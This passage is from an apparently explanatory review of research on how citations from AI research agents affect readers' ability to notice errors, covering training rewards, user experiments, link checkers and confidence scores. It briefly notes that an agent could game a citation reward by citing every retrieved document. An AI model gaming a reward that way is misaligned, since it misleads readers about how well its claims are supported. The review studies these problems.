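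The support rates and the breakdown of errors come from different sets of questions, so the small increase isn't meaningful. But the calculation suggests that the instruction mostly fixed missing and incomplete links and left the invented content unchanged. *VeriCite* (2025) reports a similar result for a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. Removing its verification step made the citations much worse but hardly changed how often the answers were correct.

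Training has produced more encouraging results. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on short-answer questions that combine several facts. An AI judge counted how many of those facts the agent had stated, backed up with its cited pages and connected to its final answer. A wrong answer earned no reward, however well the agent had cited it. A right answer earned:

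reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × (share of facts backed up ÷ best share among the agent's attempts at that question)

Under the citation reward, a correct guess with no evidence earned 0.7, and the best-supported correct answer earned 1. The comparison agents were trained only on whether their answers were right. Across four tests, the larger agent trained with the citation reward was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than its comparison agent, and 6.0 points more accurate when both could take in twice as much text. For the smaller agent, the gains were 5.1 and 8.0 points.

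This is the best evidence that requiring an agent to support its claims can make it more accurate. But the reward also required the agent to cover every part of the question, so citations may not explain all of the improvement. It also mattered that only correct answers could earn citation points. When the team let wrong answers earn them too, the smaller agent's accuracy on the BrowseComp test dropped from 17.5 to 13.3 percent, below the 14.7 percent it reached with no citation reward.

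Demanding citations can also add false content. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten models in academic writing, found fabricated references only when prompts explicitly asked for citations. The 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask contained no formal citations. A web-research agent is less likely to invent references because it can cite pages it has opened, but it can still meet the demand by citing irrelevant ones. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a training reward that deducts points for irrelevant citations, since an agent could otherwise score well by citing every document it retrieved.

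### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

The best evidence on how citations affect readers comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. In August 2024 they asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta before giving their own. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable links. Each participant saw all eight combinations once, so Theta was wrong half the time, but participants weren't told this.

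| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Sources raised agreement with right answers. They also reduced over-reliance on wrong answers, by 10 points when the answer stood alone and by 6 points when it came with an explanation. Explanations raised agreement whether the answer was right or wrong.

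The last two rows most closely match a research report, which nearly always explains its claims. In those rows, sources did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of the explanation. People agreed with 76.9 percent of the wrong answers that had both an explanation and sources, and with 78.2 percent of those that had neither.

The high agreement with wrong answers is partly due to the questions. Kim and colleagues chose ones that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answer often felt right. The effect of adding sources is more likely to carry over to other settings than the exact percentages.

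Participants also became more confident in their final answers when they saw sources. For answers without an explanation, confidence rose by 0.95 points on a seven-point scale when Theta was right and by 0.51 when it was wrong. Some of the second increase came from people who had found the error and rejected Theta's answer, so not all of that added confidence was misplaced.

People opened at least one link in about a quarter of the answers that had them, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who didn't. So 63.0 percent of the first group accepted the wrong answer, against 75.8 percent of the second. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the chance that a check exposes an error would be:

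d = 1 − 63.0 ÷ 75.8 = 0.17

That is far below the 0.7 in the invented example. At 0.17, the officer would have to check about 85 percent of the claims to make up for the rise in trust.

But the groups probably weren't alike, because people chose when to click, and someone who was sure of the answer had less reason to open a link. In a smaller study by the same team, 16 people used ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT was wrong and they checked its sources, they ended up with the right answer 7 times and ChatGPT's wrong answer 4 times, which would put d at about 0.64. A researcher was watching them, and they could also question ChatGPT further. The true value of d for ordinary readers could be anywhere between the two estimates.

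People who were shown links but opened none accepted 75.8 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 80.5 percent for people shown no links. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that links make unchecked claims more believable. By this count, more than two fifths of the drop in over-reliance came from cases where people opened no links. However, people who already knew an answer was wrong may not have bothered to click, in which case the unopened links had no effect. The experiment can't rule out that links raised trust in some readers, but it found no sign that this outweighed the benefit.

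That balance could change in a research report. Theta made one claim at a time and gave three links for it, while the officer faces dozens of claims. The researchers also found that all of Theta's sources, which they took from Perplexity, were real and relevant, whereas the pages that research agents cite often don't support the claims. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

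### Evidence on the same screen

An earlier experiment let some participants read source passages without clicking a citation. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool other people. One group saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, the passages with an explanation that cited them, or ChatGPT's arguments both for and against the claim.

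| What participants saw | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and cited explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments on both sides | 73% | 56% |

(The groups that saw no verdict judged the same claims, so the columns are comparable.)

People who saw a wrong explanation were less accurate than people who had no help. Adding citations and the full passages raised their accuracy from 35 to 43 percent, but people who saw only the passages reached 54 percent. With 16 people in each group, the increase from 35 to 43 percent could easily be due to chance. According to the paper's introduction, combining passages with explanations significantly reduced over-reliance, but the p-value the paper reports for that difference is 0.15.

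Participants who had both the explanation and the passages seem to have read the passages, since they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, compared with 1.0 minute for those who had only the explanation. Yet when the explanation was wrong, they still sided with it 57 percent of the time.

One reason may be that ChatGPT wrote its explanations from the same ten passages. It was right about 80 percent of the time when the passages contained all the evidence needed, and 68 percent when some was missing. When an agent goes wrong because a source is ambiguous or incomplete, a reader who checks that source may well make the same mistake. The Eastmere error should be easier to catch, since the council's report gives the figures for each year.

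Si and colleagues used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and current systems make far fewer errors on questions like these. The study's comparison between reading evidence and reading an argument about it is still informative. People were almost equally accurate overall with passages (73 percent) and explanations (74 percent), but these averages don't show how badly incorrect explanations misled them.

### When a wrong answer seems to have support

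In Theta's case, an attentive reader could often find the right answer in the sources. Citations are more dangerous when the cited page seems to support the error. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians who each answered 16 dermatology questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and textbooks, along with the passages it cited. They had to judge whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they kept or changed their own.

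CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent overall. Chanda and colleagues also looked at the 48 decisions in which the physician started with the right answer and CORA disagreed. Physicians kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the passages supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The gap is too large to be chance, but it doesn't prove that the passages changed anyone's mind. The researchers didn't assign supportive or unsupportive passages, so a physician who began to doubt the original answer after seeing CORA's might have read the passages more generously and then switched. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it can't show whether the citations made physicians less likely to resist wrong answers.

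These physicians had good reason, on average, to defer to CORA when its answers seemed supported. On questions that three of them rated, CORA was right 93 percent of the time when most saw support and 66 percent of the time when most didn't. But when a seemingly supported answer was wrong, the apparent support led physicians astray. Chanda and colleagues think the misleading passages were often about the right disease or drug but lacked the specific evidence needed to settle the question.

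All the physicians in this study checked. They read short passages in their own field, with the relevant sentences highlighted, yet in 23 of the 48 decisions they found support for a wrong answer. This is discouraging for the officer, because getting readers to check more would raise c in the formula but can't make up for checks that fail this often. A passage in a long council report, on a subject the reader doesn't know, would presumably be harder to judge.

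In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, by Law, Li and colleagues, citations lowered people's ratings of incorrect claims, but the display also marked each incorrect claim in red, along with the figure that contradicted it. The experiment therefore tested citations combined with an error warning, and doesn't show what a plain link would do.

A separate experiment in the same paper used only correct claims. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the claims' accuracy at 0.93 without evidence, 2.55 with a readable summary of the analysis and 2.44 with the computer code behind it. The code raised ratings almost as much as the summary did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed. The comments and printed results beside the code may have helped them. They may also have been reassured by evidence they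 couldn't evaluate, as the officer might be by a link to a technical report.

### When the cited page is wrong

Checking has a further limit, because a page can support a false claim, as the mistaken newspaper article does for the Eastmere sentence.

Suppose that 2 of the 5 false claims in the invented report are faithful copies of errors on the cited pages, and the other 3 are the agent's own mistakes. A check exposes 70 percent of the agent's mistakes but none of the copied ones. When she reads a page that agrees with a copied error, her chance of believing it rises from 70 to 90 percent:

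accepted false claims = 3 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.7c) + 2 × (0.7 + 0.2c)

| Share of claims checked | Agent's own errors believed | Copied errors believed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| 47% | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

She now has to check 47 percent of the claims, instead of 20 percent, to end up with the same 3.0 false beliefs she would get from the report without citations. If she checks every claim, about three quarters of her remaining false beliefs are copied errors.

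The split of 3 and 2 is invented. No audit of research agents provides a real one, because the audits measure whether sources support claims, not whether the claims are true. A claim can be wrong even when its source supports it, as when an answer faithfully follows an out-of-date textbook. This kind of error is easy to overlook. Chanda and colleagues reason that when CORA was wrong, no cited source could truly have supported its answer, but that holds only if the sources are correct.

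An agent may be as easy to mislead as its reader. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) varied the source of a false claim in prompts to language models. The models adopted the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it was presented as the user's belief, and they were especially likely to adopt it when it was presented as the official result of a lookup tool. Web-research agents receive their pages through such tools. Models react differently to citations, however. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) found that attaching a citation to a false claim reduced errors by Llama, Claude and GPT models but increased errors by Phi-4 and the Gemma models. Both studies put claims directly into prompts, so they can't show how often an agent copies a mistake from the web.

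Requiring citations doesn't protect readers in this case and may even favor the wrong claim. An agent that drops everything it can't cite will keep the newspaper's 31 percent. If it couldn't open the council's report, it will have no source to cite for the correct 12 percent.

A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. If ten websites took the figure from the newspaper, the officer can open all ten and find that they agree. She needs the newspaper's own source, the council's table. Searching online, the most common way to verify answers in the survey by Warren and colleagues, could lead her to it. The participants in Kim's experiment couldn't do this because the researchers had asked them not to search. A reader who is free to search may still stop at the newspaper article because it matches the report.

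## Which designs help readers notice errors?

The best-supported design shows short passages from the source beside the AI answer. In one experiment, people given these passages caught about 80 percent of wrong answers, slightly more than people given the whole article, and they worked faster. People given an AI-written explanation were faster still but caught only about 40 percent. Confidence labels and highlighting raised or lowered trust, but there is little evidence that they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Software can remove most dead links before a report reaches its reader, but a working link may still not support the claim.

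In all the reader tests, participants judged single answers or short texts rather than long research reports, so applying the results to the transport officer's report involves some guesswork.

### Passages, full pages and explanations

Ordinary links to sources help somewhat. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found in an experiment that sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Showing the supporting passage beside the claim saves readers from opening the source and searching through it.

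Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested this with 162 people in the United States. Participants judged AI answers about three news articles on threatened animals. The five answers for each article covered the study's location, the technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. A language model wrote the wrong answers on request, and a researcher edited them to match the style of the right ones. In one article, feeding the predators of a Scottish grouse cut attacks on nests from 53 to 22 percent, but the wrong answer gave the result as a 35 percent rise in breeding success.

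One group could open the full article, another could open the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the last could open an AI explanation.

| What people could open | Seconds per judgment | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 91% | 74% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 84% | 81% | 4.3 |
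| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 98% | 41% | 5.4 |

Irons and colleagues don't give exact figures for right and wrong answers separately, but readers can work them out. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance rate and lowers accuracy, so if w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

acceptance − accuracy = 0.3 × w − 0.3 × (1 − w)

People with an explanation accepted 86.5 percent of all answers and judged 80.8 percent correctly. The difference is 5.7 points, which makes w about 0.59.

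On wrong answers, the explanation group did far worse than either of the other groups, and the researchers' own tests confirm this. The three groups' overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, but that doesn't show the explanation was harmless, because a person who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 70 percent.

We can measure how well people told right answers from wrong ones by subtracting the share of wrong answers they accepted from the share of right answers they accepted. The difference was 65 percentage points with the full article, 65 with the passages and 39 with the explanation. People therefore judged answers as well with the passages as with the full article, but they were slightly more suspicious of both right and wrong answers and spent 13 fewer seconds on each.

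Readers judge claims faster with explanations than with the full article, but they catch a smaller share of the errors, so catching one takes about as long. If 5 percent of a report's claims are false, a reader must judge 1 ÷ (0.05 × share of wrong answers caught) claims to catch one error. At the speeds in the table, that takes about 21 minutes with the full article, 14 with passages and 21 with explanations. These figures are rough because the speeds come from correct judgments only. But readers with passages would wrongly reject about four true claims for every error they caught, compared with two for readers with the full article.

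The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that "a different AI" would check whether each answer was correct. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained that an answer was wrong. The result therefore shows how misleading a one-sided justification can be, and an honest second opinion might do better. Still, a research agent's prose is closer to a one-sided justification, since it usually argues for the claims it makes.

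People with explanations also trusted the AI that produced the answers more, by over a point, although all three groups saw answers of the same quality. They didn't trust the explanation itself any more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Passages may work less well for complicated claims. For short facts, such as a location, the kind of help made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, people with the full article did better than people with explanations and somewhat better than people with passages, though the latter gap could be due to chance. Three paragraphs can leave out something the reader needs. For example, if the council's ridership table has its years in a heading and the 31 percent in a row far below, a passage could show the officer the figure without the period it covers.

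These participants also checked nearly everything, partly because the researchers excluded articles on which people had hardly opened the help. Ordinary readers check much less. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made evidence easier to reach by putting two documents in the same window as an AI system's verdict on a claim. The 208 participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. They named the evidence as their most useful information, whether or not the verdict was right. In a small earlier trial, people had read the evidence so closely that they ignored the verdict, so the researchers changed the task and limited it to five minutes per claim.

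Everyone in that experiment had the evidence, so the results can't show how many errors it helped people catch. People who trusted the system more tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to rely on the evidence. The readers most likely to accept an error may therefore be the least likely to look at a passage that would expose it, which is a problem for any design that leaves users to read the evidence themselves.

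### Confidence and source labels

A label such as "high confidence" is quick to read, but its meaning can be unclear. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues showed mock-ups of such labels to eight people aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was right or as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during their interview.

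If the Eastmere sentence were labeled "85 percent confident", one officer would allow for a 15 percent chance of error, while another would assume that someone had checked the figure and copy it into her memo.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults, published in October 2026. Each person looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot explained how to care for a houseplant, calculated the acceleration of a block, or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and its answer was either right or wrong. Some people also saw a confidence label, a larger version of the label in a bubble, or a percentage. Others saw source icons, with or without a sentence on how well the sources agreed. A control group saw only the answer.

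| What differed | Average rating of the answer's accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.78 |
| Wrong answer | 3.63 |
| High-confidence signal | 3.77 |
| Low-confidence signal | 3.62 |

The researchers assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right, yet these signals changed people's ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The signals didn't detectably widen or narrow the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers.

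This gives a rough idea of what accurate labels might do, although it didn't test them. If right answers always came with high confidence and wrong ones with low confidence, the two effects would add up to a gap of about 0.3 points (0.15 + 0.15) on the five-point scale. That would double the gap but still leave it small. People might respond more strongly once they had learned that the labels were reliable, but they couldn't learn that from a single screenshot.

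No indicator, including source icons, raised trust significantly above the level in the control group. People trusted answers with source icons or a short confidence label slightly more than answers with a percentage, even though most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. The screenshot had no links to open, so the study measured the effect of seeing source icons, not of checking the sources.

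When participants learned whether the answer was right, the indicators stopped mattering. Trust rose by about half a point for right answers and fell by 1.4 points for wrong ones. On average, trust fell further after a high-confidence signal than after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious labels may be safer, because people judge a confident error harshly. But readers can only judge an error harshly if they discover it, and the officer may never learn that her 31 percent covers two years.

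### Highlighting uncertain passages

A label applies to a whole answer, whereas highlighting can point to the sentence that needs checking. Li and Aral showed 817 people Google's AI answers with colored passages, which the researchers had chosen by hand. Green meant a search had probably found similar content, and orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colors and others had only orange.

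Highlighting lowered trust in the answers and willingness to share them, compared with the same text in plain type. The drop was larger with orange alone, but it also occurred when green marked the well-supported passages. People also spent less time on each highlighted answer, so the colors don't seem to have prompted closer reading. The highlighted answers had no source links, so readers could doubt an orange sentence but had little means of checking it.

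These results don't show whether highlighting made people better judges of accuracy. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so someone who trusted the green sentences more and the orange ones less could have given the same rating as someone who trusted the whole answer a little less. Highlighting significantly lowered trust in the inflation answer, which was wrong, but it also lowered trust in the answers about climate change, healthcare and taxes.

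A design can lower trust without calibrating it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) uses a standard distinction between overtrust, which exceeds what a system can do, and undertrust, which falls short of it. Ana, the reader in the earlier example, was 80 percent confident in each of 20 claims, of which 16 were true. If a warning lowers her confidence in every claim to 60 percent, she undertrusts them. Her calibration error rises from 0 to 20 points, and she still can't tell which 4 claims are false. If she uses only claims she is at least 70 percent sure of, she will now discard all 20, including the 16 true ones.

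People may trust an AI system less after seeing it make a mistake. Among 187 ChatGPT users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues, 31 percent said hallucinations had significantly reduced their trust. After seeing an example in the survey, one person wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure. About 11 percent instead adjusted their trust to the importance of the task. Importance is a sensible guide to what to check, but important claims aren't more likely to be false than trivial ones.

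Warren and colleagues describe two other experiments on highlighting with more encouraging results. In one, Do and colleagues highlighted text according to how factual it was, which made answers easier to validate and increased trust. In the other, Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain parts, which reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more right answers. Studies therefore need to measure reliance on wrong answers separately from reliance on right ones, because a design that reduces the first can also reduce the second.

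### Checking links before the reader sees them

Software could do some of the reader's checking in advance. Rao and colleagues found fabricated links in the answers of every system they tested. They built urlhealth, a tool that a language model can use while it writes. It requests each link and labels it live, dead, probably fabricated or unknown, using the same archive check as the team's audit. "Unknown" means the server gave an unclear response or none.

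The model reads the results, replaces or removes bad links, and can run the tool again. Rao and colleagues tried this with three search-enabled models on 435 questions from experts in various fields.

| Model | Bad links before | Bad links after | Unknown after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

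The improvement is large, but probably a little smaller than reported. The paper's breakdown still lists 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's links as probably fabricated, which is inconsistent with a total of 0.6 percent. Adding the dead and probably fabricated links gives 2.4 percent for GPT-5.1, 0.7 percent for Gemini and 0.5 percent for Claude. When the team opened 600 of the unknown links in a real browser, 11 percent were dead, which would add one or two percentage points for each model.

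The models may have achieved part of this by citing fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question in the team's main test and 11 when it had the tool. Claude's count fell from 28 to 18. The two tests differed in other ways, and the paper doesn't report whether the models kept the claims without citations or dropped both. Correcting links also requires a capable model. The small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links the tool had already rejected, and 7.5 percent of its final links were bad.

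urlhealth can establish that a page exists, which is the first of the four tests of a citation, but not that the page is on topic, supports the claim or is correct. Both the council's report and the mistaken newspaper article would pass. Correcting links might even make some errors harder to notice. A reader who clicks a fabricated link gets an error page and knows at once that something is wrong. If the model replaces that link with a live page that is on roughly the right subject but doesn't support the claim, she has to read the page to find out. Rao and colleagues didn't test whether corrected citations supported their claims, so nobody knows how often this happens.

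### A confidence score for each claim

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a research agent that attaches confidence scores to claims throughout its reports. A planner divides the user's question into sections, and a researcher model answers smaller questions for each one. The researcher model alternates between thinking, searching and reading, and updates a confidence score as it goes. In the paper's example, the score was 3 when the model had only a list of search results and 8 after it had read a page that confirmed the main point. A writer then assembles the report and includes the scores in the text.

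These scores are trained to reflect how well the evidence so far supports a conclusion. They come closer to testing support than a link checker does, but they don't compare a finished sentence with the page it cites. They also can't establish that a conclusion is true. If the agent misread the council's report and then found the 31 percent in the newspaper, the apparent agreement could raise its confidence in the error. The scores also don't show whether links in the final report work.

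The confidence scores are not very accurate. On a test of search questions, the agent had a calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for the next-best model, Claude 4 Sonnet. An error of 0.34 is roughly what we would see if claims with 80 percent confidence were right 46 percent of the time. Yuan and colleagues measured calibration on answers to separate questions, not on claims in reports, which have no answer key.

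The paper's example report, on three well-known investors, shows how hard the confidence scores would be to use. The paper defines high confidence as a score above 6 and gives two examples: the share of Apple stock in one investor's portfolio, and Warren Buffett's preference for companies with lasting advantages, such as Coca-Cola. Neither scores above 6 in the report, where the Apple figure has a 6, Buffett's preference a 5 and the Coca-Cola holding a 3. A reader who used the scores to decide what to check would start with Charlie Munger's "mental models", which also scored 3 but are among the best-documented ideas in the report.

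According to the abstract, the method significantly increases user trust, but the experiments test only the agent, not its readers. More trust wouldn't be enough to help readers notice errors. For that, the score has to be lower for false claims than for true ones, and readers have to act on the difference.

### Shorter reports and deliberate pauses

A shorter report exposes readers to fewer false claims and lets them check a larger share of the rest. Suppose the officer has 11 minutes, which is enough for 20 checks at 33 seconds each. Each check of a false claim exposes the error 81 percent of the time, as the passages did for Irons and colleagues, and she believes 70 percent of the false claims that she doesn't catch. If 5 percent of claims are false, the number she ends up believing is:

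report with 100 claims: 5 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.81) = 2.9

report with 40 claims: 2 × 0.7 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.81) = 0.8

She believes 59 percent of the false claims in the long report and 42 percent of those in the short one. But with the short report she never sees 57 true claims, some of which she may have needed. The calculation also assumes that shortening the report doesn't change the error rate. A strict length limit could raise the rate by removing qualifications, such as the time period in the Eastmere sentence.

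Making readers pause leaves the report intact but takes more of their time. One way to do this is cognitive forcing, which *Show me the evidence* describes as making people predict the outcome before they see the AI system's output. An officer who first had to guess how much ridership rose in a year might write down 10 percent, then be surprised enough by the report's figure of 31 percent to open the source. But she probably couldn't make a useful guess about many other claims, since she asked for the report to learn about them.

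Two earlier experiments included some kind of pause, but neither compared it with having no pause. Physicians using CORA had to answer each question alone first. They still gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had started out right and CORA disagreed. Participants in the screenshot experiment had to spend at least 30 seconds on one short answer, and they still rated right and wrong answers almost the same. Time to think may not help much when readers have nothing to compare the claim with. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 100 claims would also take 50 minutes, though pausing only at the ten most important figures would take five.

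A gentler approach is to prompt the reader to check. *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, by Sohn, Hong and Park, describes a study in which six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot's help. Half of the chatbot's answers began with "I'm not sure". Participants opened the source for 70 percent of those answers and for 30 percent of the others. After opening a source, they adopted 58 percent of the answers if the citation matched and 16 percent if it was unrelated.

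The pilot had six participants, so its results are only a hint, and some of the numbers are strange. The paper's totals imply that people who didn't open the source adopted nearly all the answers with unrelated citations but only about 62 percent of those with matching ones, even though they had no way of telling the two apart. Sohn and colleagues also made half of the chatbot's quiz answers right, but they broke down the results by whether the citation matched, not by whether the answer was right. The pilot suggests that cautious wording can get people to look at sources, but it can't show that they caught more errors.

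### Comparing the designs

| Design | Citation tests it covers | Effect on noticing errors | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages beside the claim | Topic and support, if the reader reads them and nothing important is missing | People caught 81% of wrong answers and discriminated as well as with the full article | 33 seconds per claim, and more true claims rejected |
| AI explanation | None independently | People caught 41% of wrong answers | 25 seconds per claim, and misplaced trust |
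| Confidence label | None | Ratings followed the label, whether or not the answer was right | Little time, but an unclear meaning |
| Source icons | None | No significant gain in trust over no icons | Little time |
| Highlighting | Support, roughly, if the colors are accurate | Lower trust in Li and Aral; mixed results elsewhere | Less trust in sound answers too |
| Link checking | Existence | Not measured with readers | A longer wait, and possibly fewer links |
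| Score for each claim | Support, as an estimate | Not measured with readers | Effort to interpret the scores |
| "I'm not sure" | None | More source checking among six people | About half a minute per extra check |
| Shorter report | None | Fewer errors to see, by calculation | Lost true claims |
| Forced pause | None | No comparison in the experiments above | 30 seconds or more each time |

No design in the table checks whether the cited page is correct, so even an accurate excerpt from the mistaken newspaper article would mislead the officer. Showing passages from two sources side by side would give her a better chance of noticing the error, because the council's yearly figures would contradict the article. But the agent would have to find both sources and recognize that they disagree, which agents often fail to do.

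Irons and colleagues gave each person only one kind of help. In a real product, the officer could read the passages first and open the full report when they seemed incomplete. This might preserve most of the time savings on simple facts and lead her to wrongly reject fewer claims, provided she could tell when a passage had left something out.
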